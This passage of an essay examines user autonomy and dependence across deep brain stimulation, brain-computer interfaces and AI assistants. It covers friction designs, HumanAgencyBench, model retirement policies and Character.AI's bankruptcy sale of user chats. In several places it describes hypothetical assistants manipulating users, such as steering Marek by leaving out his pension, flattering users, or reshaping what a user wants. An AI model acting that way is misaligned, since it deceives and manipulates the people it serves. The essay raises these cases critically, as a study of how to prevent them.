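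The man was in a fairly ordinary mood when he made that request, so it may well have been autonomous. The refusal rested mainly on the lack of evidence that a higher setting would help him. In a clearer case from 1986, an American woman with chronic pain could trigger the stimulation herself and adjust the current, and she discovered that it gave her erotic pleasure. Over two years she came to spend whole days pressing the button, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family eventually urged her to get help. She had about as much control over her device as a patient could have, but each press changed the state of mind in which she decided whether to press again.

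For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on closed-loop DBS. Some would let people with tremor adjust their own stimulation more freely than people with OCD, whose electrodes may stimulate the brain's reward circuit. Some also wanted to restrict clinicians, and one suggested that they should need the patient's permission for every change to the settings.

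Constant control is also a burden. One researcher imagined a device that would alert the patient before turning itself down, so that the patient could overrule it. This could work for an occasional change, but if a device adjusts itself every few seconds, the alerts would interrupt its user all day. Some trials instead let patients switch from automatic adjustment back to conventional stimulation whenever they like. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight people tried each mode at home for two weeks, and six chose to stay on automatic adjustment. Only three of the eight had clearly improved on it. All of them knew which mode was on, so expectations may have influenced the choice, but they also had two weeks' experience of each mode to base it on.

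Automatic adjustment also gives power to whoever defines the target. Another of the researchers worried about a device that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania and brings the symptoms back. In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) argues that the way engineers design the recording, classification and trigger builds other people's assumptions into the user's decisions. Even a patient with an override button may have a device that follows someone else's judgment of how much happiness is too much.

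Sometimes another person has to notice the problem. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, two of ten patients became hypomanic while clinicians were adjusting their stimulators. Both were in hospital, so staff noticed quickly, and the symptoms disappeared once the current was reduced or stopped. At home, relatives have to notice instead. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends collecting their reports because patients may be unaware of a change. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients choose in advance a caregiver who can help with the settings or get medical help. Marek could similarly have his assistant hold any resignation letter until he has shown it to his wife.

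### The Slow–Fast proposal

In September 2026, Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed a way to decide how much an AI should do for someone who communicates or moves through a brain-computer interface. A supervisory layer, or gate, would choose one of three modes at each moment:

m = π(E, U, S, F, G).

Here *m* is the mode and π is the rule for choosing it. The choice depends on the evidence from the brain signal (*E*), how uncertain that evidence is (*U*), the stakes (*S*), the user's state, such as fatigue (*F*), and the goals the user or clinician has set (*G*). The last column of the table extends the idea to assistants, which the proposal does not cover.

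| Mode | When the gate chooses it | In a brain-computer interface | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Intent is clear and little is at stake | Completes a word | Corrects a typing error |
| Guarded | Intent is somewhat uncertain | Shows ranked alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation | Offers two replies that take different positions |
| Slow | Uncertainty or stakes are high | Asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, or hands back control | Holds a resignation letter until the user confirms the decision itself |

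In slow mode, Armando's device would have shown him the words "leave" and "friend" before speaking them.

The gate is meant to prevent what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting, in which a system that keeps adapting to its user may get better at a short-term measure of success while a lasting goal suffers. Suppose a speech interface learns which sentences its user accepts fastest. The average time to accept a sentence falls from four seconds to two, which would count as an improvement in an evaluation based on speed, but the share of sentences that the user later endorses as what they meant falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

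Nagarajan therefore wants researchers to measure authorship as well as task success. They would ask users whether the output was theirs, count how often users override the system, and test how well users perform when the system helps less. To separate the effect of the AI's help from errors in reading the brain, they could run the same recorded signals through the decoder alone, the decoder with sentence completion, and a version that completes sentences more cautiously when the signal is unclear.

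This proposal has not been tested in an experiment and sets no thresholds for switching modes. A threshold for fatigue would be hard to set, because fast help spares a tired user effort, but the proposal also lists fatigue as a reason to stop and ask for clarification. Stakes would be even harder for an assistant to judge, since Ines's refusal to her brother looks much like any other short email. Asking her to confirm would not have been enough either, because she did read the draft and press send. Her case is a good reason to ask people later whether a message was theirs, instead of counting their approvals.

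### Making people think first

The most direct way to keep users involved is to ask for their view before giving them the assistant's. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested this and five other kinds of friction, meaning deliberate obstacles in an otherwise easy task. Twenty-four people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that each added one kind of friction. One version made users draft their own answer first, then commented on the draft and added ideas. Another replied only with questions. A third blurred its answer unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which took both hands.

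All six designs made people feel more ownership of the result than the ordinary chatbot did, but they also took longer and felt like more work. Holding down four keys doesn't improve reasoning, so some of the extra ownership may come from effort of any kind, or from having to write the text because copying was impractical. The designs had less consistent effects on what people remembered. Chen and Gero conclude that friction helps when people put the effort into the task and hinders them when they put it into operating the interface. The same obstacle could help or hinder, depending on what the person was trying to achieve.

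An experiment by Zhi and colleagues found that starting alone, before getting AI help, could improve people's critical thinking if they had enough time. This suggests that the method suits a decision due next month better than one due in five minutes.

Offering considerations instead of a verdict leaves the last step to the user, as in the non-oracle requests that Cheng and colleagues describe. But someone still has to choose the considerations, and that choice can steer the user. Marek's assistant steered him with accurate facts, and a series of questions can steer just as well. Describing the assistant's values to users may help a little. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports that this cut writers' reliance by about 35 per cent, but had less effect when the description presented the AI's values alongside the writer's own.

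People often dislike being slowed down. According to Chen and Gero, friction in social media apps has reduced mindless scrolling but repeatedly annoyed users. A company that adds friction to its assistant risks losing customers to one that doesn't, especially because many people already prefer a sycophantic chatbot.

### Limits on an assistant that acts and remembers

The usual safeguard for agents is a request for approval, as when a dot asks before claiming a refund. Someone who gets forty such requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to save them for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI in virtual and augmented reality, combines approval with rollback, the ability to undo what the agent has done. In one example, a calendar asks for confirmation before someone books over planned rest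 days. Rollback lets an agent do more without asking, but it works only for actions that can be undone, such as deleting one of Ines's appointments, and not for a message her brother has already read.

Visible memory would let users see what an assistant is assuming about them. If Marek's assistant had shown him that its plan relied on a two-year-old note, he could have deleted the note. The argument for visible memory is mostly common sense. Reviewing stored facts takes time, and few people will go through hundreds of them, so an assistant would do better to show the two or three that affect the decision at hand.

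Limits on unprompted suggestions work earlier, by stopping the assistant from raising an idea at all. This matters because even a suggestion that the user rejects can set the topic. A user might welcome unprompted help with refunds and deadlines but rule it out for relationships and career changes. The drawback is that the user may miss something useful, such as a good job they would never have searched for.

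Working regularly without the assistant shows people what they can still do and gives them practice. The best evidence is indirect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, two weeks without AI eventually left people feeling more competent than a single day did, so an occasional day off may be too short to make much difference. For personal decisions, working without the assistant could simply mean talking to a friend before opening the app.

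Usage reports are meant to show people their habits. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a feature, launched in beta on 9 July, that summarises what someone has used Claude for, and when, over up to a year. The summary may show that a person often reworks email drafts in their own voice. Users can set quiet hours or break reminders, though they can dismiss both. The feature also occasionally prompts them to name "one thing you want to keep doing yourself", and offers them the chance to discuss their answer with Claude.

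The feature works only if Claude's memory is on, and Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges even high-level summaries can reveal sensitive patterns. Users may well learn something from it, since most people in Cheng and colleagues' study misjudged their own habits. But Anthropic's announcement gives no evidence that the reports change anyone's behaviour. The company's survey linked wellbeing more to how people used AI than to how much they used it, so a count of the personal judgments someone had left to Claude would probably be more useful than a chart of their hours.

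### Rules, tests and rewards

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users' choices. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by emphasizing facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and reliance on it is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Leaving out Marek's pension to keep him on course would be wrong under either document, though a model might not follow its written rules.

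Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that support users' agency. One language model played the users, and another scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults. In one test, the user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models consistently handed the decision back in early trials, so the researchers made the test harder by having the user give reasons for wanting to be told what to do, such as stress.

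The models' support for agency was low to moderate, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In that test, the user holds an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional like money. A good answer works with the odd value instead of talking the user out of it. The result suggests that an assistant can be good at handing decisions back to users and still push them towards what most other people would want.

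Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a score to maximise. Its users are simulated, its tests are brief, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered. Marek's assistant might have passed the benchmark's tests on any single evening and still steered him over six weeks.

Developers could also train an assistant by rewarding advice when users say a month later that they still stand behind their decision, instead of rewarding immediate approval, which users tend to give even to risky conversations. This would catch some of the messages that people quickly regretted.

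Asking users later whether they endorse a choice has its own problems. Many would not reply, and some might regret a sensible job move only because the new employer closed. An assistant could also gain endorsement by changing what its user wants, just as brain stimulation can make a patient content with being stimulated. A better approach, adapted from Christman's test, would be to show users what the assistant told them and what it left out, and then ask whether they still endorse the choice.

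### Moving to another city for a job

Suppose the hospital offering Marek a job is in a city three hours away. His take-home pay would rise by $500 a month and his rent by $450. He asks two assistants whether he should go.

| Stage | Verdict-giving assistant | Authorship-preserving assistant |
|---|---|---|
| His first question | Tells him to go, with five good reasons | Asks which way he leans and what he hopes will change |
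| His reason, fewer night shifts | Never learns it | Checks the offer and tells him it has just as many nights |
| Money | Stresses the extra $500 | Shows that he would keep $50 of it, and lose part of his pension |
| His wife | Drafts a message telling her the news | Asks what she thinks, and suggests finding out before going further |
| He asks for its opinion | Repeats its advice | Leans towards staying, and explains what would change its view |
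| The acceptance letter | Sends it after one tap | Points out what he can't undo, asks him to confirm, then sends it |

Marek might still go. He may learn that his wife has wanted for years to live nearer her parents, and decide that this matters more to him than the night shifts. He would then be rejecting the second assistant's advice for a reason he can explain.

Much of the second assistant's advantage comes from better information. The gap between the two would be much smaller if the first had mentioned the night shifts, the rent and the pension before telling him to go. Some gap would remain, because the first assistant had no way of finding out that the night shifts mattered to him. The second assistant also influences him. By asking what he hoped would change, it made him think about his dissatisfaction, and a question about which friends he would miss might have led him to a different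 conclusion. The assistant should let him see its list of considerations and add his own.

The second conversation might take half an hour longer, plus an evening with his wife. The extra time is worth spending on a decision about where to live, but people wouldn't accept it when choosing a film.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

An adult who asks a plain question can reasonably resent being asked to reflect before getting an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. The objection is strongest when the user asks for a fact. If Marek asks how much pension he would lose, making him guess first would waste his time and treat him like a pupil.

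On questions of judgment, an assistant can ask the user questions first and still give an answer. The second assistant gave Marek its opinion when he asked for it. If it had kept replying with questions, it would have been deciding for him that he could not handle advice. Someone in a crisis, or with nobody else to ask, may need a clear recommendation right away.

The German neurologist's refusal to turn up the voltage is only limited support for withholding help. He had examined his patient and would have had to make the change himself, to a setting with no proven benefit. A software company knows much less about most of its users, and a user can ignore an opinion about a job more easily than a patient can ignore four volts of stimulation. A company may also withhold advice mainly to avoid blame if the advice turns out badly, and describe this as respect for autonomy.

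Users could choose the friction themselves. In January, Marek might tell his assistant to ask for his own view first on anything to do with work or family, so when it did this in March it would be following his instructions. But he could switch the rule off on an evening when he was tired and most needed it, just as Claude's users can dismiss their quiet hours. A compromise would be to offer a setting that takes a day to change. It would still restrict Marek that evening, but he would have chosen the rule himself and could remove it by the next night.

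## What is owed to a user who comes to depend on a device or an assistant?

A design that keeps the user in charge helps only while someone runs the device or assistant. Rita Leggett lost her implant after its maker ran out of money, and GPT-4o's users lost their model when OpenAI chose to retire it. Ethicists have debated what researchers and companies owe someone in Leggett's position, and part of that debate applies to assistants.

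### Why surgeons remove implants, and who pays

Vooijs and colleagues sorted their 100 publications on explantation by the considerations each one raised. A single publication could raise several.

| Consideration | Publications out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Medical complications, such as infection | 83 |
| Hardware faults, such as a broken lead | 44 |
| Little or no benefit | 26 |
| The patient's autonomy | 12 |
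| Identity | 7 |
| Changes in thinking or behaviour | 6 |
| Legal reasons | 2 |
| Privacy and data | 0 |

The counts for autonomy and identity are low partly because 77 of the publications were medical and only 20 were ethical analyses. The search also ended in September 2023, so it missed most of the debate that followed Leggett's case report.

One argument in this literature is that consent to an implant does not include consent to its removal. Gilbert and two colleagues apply this even to medical emergencies. A patient who accepted the risk of infection beforehand may still refuse removal when an infection develops, and in their view doctors who override her are coercing her. Vooijs and colleagues answer a related argument by pointing out that doctors are supposed to prevent unnecessary harm. But good intentions are not enough if the patient has no real way to refuse. A clear consent form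 also doesn't guarantee that people have thought about removal. One trial participant said he "did not really focus on the end" because he was hoping for relief.

When a trial ends, researchers can keep the device running, switch it off but leave it in place, or remove it. Some ethicists hold that researchers must keep supporting anyone who benefits. Others reply that lifelong support could make trials too expensive to run, and that a participant who wants the device out might have to pay for the operation. One study put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulation system at $12,729. Maintenance can matter just as much outside trials. Two people with Parkinson's disease became severely ill because they could not afford emergency replacements for their stimulators. Cost is a fair reason to limit what researchers promise, but they should settle those limits before the money runs out.

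### Consent before and after living with an implant

Zhao and Lin treat as separate questions whether a participant's consent was valid when she signed and whether it still justifies removing the implant later. They accept that many experiences, such as childbirth or a mastectomy, change people in ways they could not have foreseen. But they argue that an implant differs because the device surgeons would remove may have become part of how the person acts. Nicole, a brain-computer interface user whom Kögel and colleagues interviewed, stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and began saying that she moved her arm.

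They want researchers to ask for consent again once a participant can control the device reliably, when she reports that it has changed her daily life, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she raises the subject. If her device might be removed, an ethics committee would work through five steps.

| Step | What the committee asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integration | Does she depend on the device or feel that it is part of her? | If not, the usual end-of-trial rules apply |
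| 2. Safety | Would keeping it pose a serious medical risk that doctors can't manage? How much harm would removal do? | If the risk is too great, removal may be necessary, with psychological support |
| 3. Preference | What does she want now? | A competent participant's clear wish carries great weight, and an undecided one gets time and counselling |
| 4. Feasibility | Who will replace batteries, update software and monitor her health? | If nobody will, she learns what keeping an unsupported device would mean, and the committee reconsiders |
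| 5. Decision | Is keeping it wanted, safe and feasible? | If so, she keeps it, with regular review. If it is unsafe or infeasible, surgeons remove it, with support and an acknowledgement of her loss |

The first step gives too little protection to someone who feels no bond with her implant but does not want another operation. It is also hard to apply, because Zhao and Lin count blaming oneself for the device's errors as a sign of integration, yet some users in those interviews blamed themselves and then suspected the machine.

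The fourth step would have decided Leggett's case. With no company to maintain her device, the procedure would probably have led to the same operation, though she would have had more say beforehand and better care afterwards. To change the outcome, someone would have had to set money aside before the first surgery. Zhao and Lin estimate that their reviews would add only three or four meetings over several years, so they would cost little compared with maintaining the device.

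### Which duties carry over to assistants

Losing an assistant doesn't require surgery, and a competitor usually offers something similar, so providers owe users less than implant researchers owe participants. But new users are no better than trial participants at foreseeing how much they will come to rely on the technology. Goering and colleagues argue that researchers become morally entangled with participants whose dependence they have helped to create. A company that advertises its agent as an extension of the user has arguably helped to create dependence too.

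This is a reason for providers to give notice, allow a transition period, let users take their data with them and disclose changes in the product's behaviour. None of these duties requires a company to run a product for ever.

Developers already get fairly long notice. OpenAI promises them at least six months before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It gave them only three months' notice for GPT-4o, announcing in October 2026 that access would end in January. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, and developers using Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days' notice in November 2026.

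People who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT had much less time. Sam Altman had pledged "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business and education customers, who were less likely to be attached to the model, could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that they had built.

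Anthropic has gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains, without promising the same for other models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights don't help a user unless somebody runs them, and the promise covers only the company's lifetime, so it offers little protection against the kind of failure that led to Leggett losing her implant.

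Moving memory between assistants has become easier. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells users how to have Claude write out what it remembers so they can paste it into another service. Importing memory into Claude is still experimental, and Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives steps for moving whole chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude. Users have reason to check what they transfer, because an old mistake, such as the outdated note behind Marek's resignation plan, would move too.

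Users get less information about changes to an assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI told users in its *Model release notes* to expect answers from GPT-5.2 Instant that were "more measured and grounded in tone". That might explain why a familiar assistant suddenly sounds different, but Marek could not learn from it whether the assistant had become more likely to agree with him, which matters more if he is asking it about his job.

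### When the provider fails

Character.AI found a buyer when it failed, but the sale raised a different problem from NeuroVista's closure. Its users talk to invented characters that may act as friends, therapists or lovers. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered its models and its users' conversations for sale. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

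Forty-two attorneys general opposed Character.AI's sale of user data, arguing that the company had broken its word (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Users still had reason to expect confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

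Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company less than three weeks old, won the auction for the platform. Character.AI had tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the bid as over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was cash. Character.AI says that the service will continue and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. In early December the sale still needed the court's approval.

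For an adult who depends on one of the characters, this is probably better than a shutdown. But a character can't remember a user without their past conversations, so keeping the companion means giving the new owner the chats. Zhao and Lin's distinction applies here, because a user who agreed to confide in one company has not agreed to confide in its buyer. Before the transfer, Character.AI could ask each adult whether to move the conversations, delete them or send the user a copy. Users who dread losing a companion would feel pressure to agree to the move, but they would at least have a choice.

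### Should an assistant have a lawyer's duties?

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act for someone who can't easily check their work. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose similar duties for AI that interprets brain signals. Providers would owe users loyalty, which means not putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's. They would also owe a duty of care, which means testing and monitoring the system and supporting the user's own decisions. Under a duty of confidentiality, they could share brain data only for the user's benefit and with explicit consent. A separate "guardian" model would check each action the AI proposed and block any that broke these duties. Regulators and independent reviewers would oversee the guardian, since a company under financial pressure could alter it.

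The proposal relies on the fact that users can't see how a device has interpreted their brain signals or step in within milliseconds. Someone reading an assistant's advice can take a week over it, but Marek took weeks and still didn't notice that the pension was missing. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had also proposed such duties for online platforms that hold sensitive data. If the confidentiality rule covered chats as well as brain data, Character.AI would have needed its users' consent to sell their chats.

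Fiduciary duties would not require a company to keep an assistant running indefinitely. A lawyer can usually stop representing a client, but must give reasonable notice and hand over the file. An assistant's user needs similar protections if the company shuts the assistant down.

The duty of loyalty is harder to apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a user's best interest is difficult to define without restricting the user's autonomy, and they suggest letting users overrule the system. Even so, a loyal assistant might conclude that Marek was better off staying put and steer him toward staying. A rule against exploiting him would be easier to enforce and leave him to decide what is good for him.

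### Cognitive liberty and abrupt withdrawal

Cognitive liberty is the right to control one's own thinking without interference. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, apply it to people who think things through in long exchanges with an assistant. They argue that disrupting those exchanges disrupts the person's reasoning, so a provider owes a justification in proportion to what it cuts off. They need to show only that the assistant supports the person's thinking, not that it is part of anyone's mind. Exporting the assistant's memory would not fully meet the concern, because it preserves a description of the user but not the lost working environment.

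Their main example is the retirement of GPT-4o, which they say affected an estimated 800,000 people. They object that institutions treated users' complaints as evidence of unhealthy dependency instead of asking what those users had lost.

This is a good argument for explaining a withdrawal and giving users time to adjust. It is weaker as an argument against withdrawing anything, since closing a library does not violate its readers' freedom of thought. It is stronger when a company has encouraged people to rely on its product, or changes how the product responds while they are still using it.

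### Cost, safety and entrenched dependence

Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, and OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. These are good reasons to retire a model eventually, but weaker reasons to limit notice to 15 days, because the cost of a longer transition is temporary.

Safety is a better reason to act fast. If a model is encouraging delusions, giving users six months' notice before withdrawing it exposes them to that danger for six more months. But acting fast can also harm users. Bye and Kuhlmann report that after China prohibited companies from engineering emotional dependence, major platforms removed their companion features entirely, cutting millions of users off from their past interactions. A provider can stop a dangerous behaviour immediately and still let people retrieve their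 conversations.

Longer transitions and easy exports could also prolong an unhealthy reliance. Zhao and Lin list pathological dependence among the risks of letting people keep their implants. The danger is probably small for most users of assistants, because volunteers coped well with a temporary break from AI. Someone who can't manage without an AI companion may do better with a gradual reduction than a sudden stop, but this is a guess because researchers haven't yet compared the two.

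### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to an assistant designed to keep users from leaving, but it is unlikely to apply to one that is discontinued. The Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, but this requirement is about supervising the system, not keeping users in charge of their own choices.

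Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. UNESCO adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Both are more relevant to implants than to chat histories.

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in many situations, to remind people that they are talking to software. Neither law gives users a right to notice before a companion becomes unavailable. According to AiSeek's news summary *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), chatbot safety laws in several states are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorneys general argue that the Character.AI sale could violate them.

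European data protection law comes closest to requiring companies to let users take an assistant's memory of them to another service. People can demand the personal data they have provided, in a form that another service can read. That right does not clearly extend to what the assistant has inferred about them, which may be much of what makes the assistant feel familiar.
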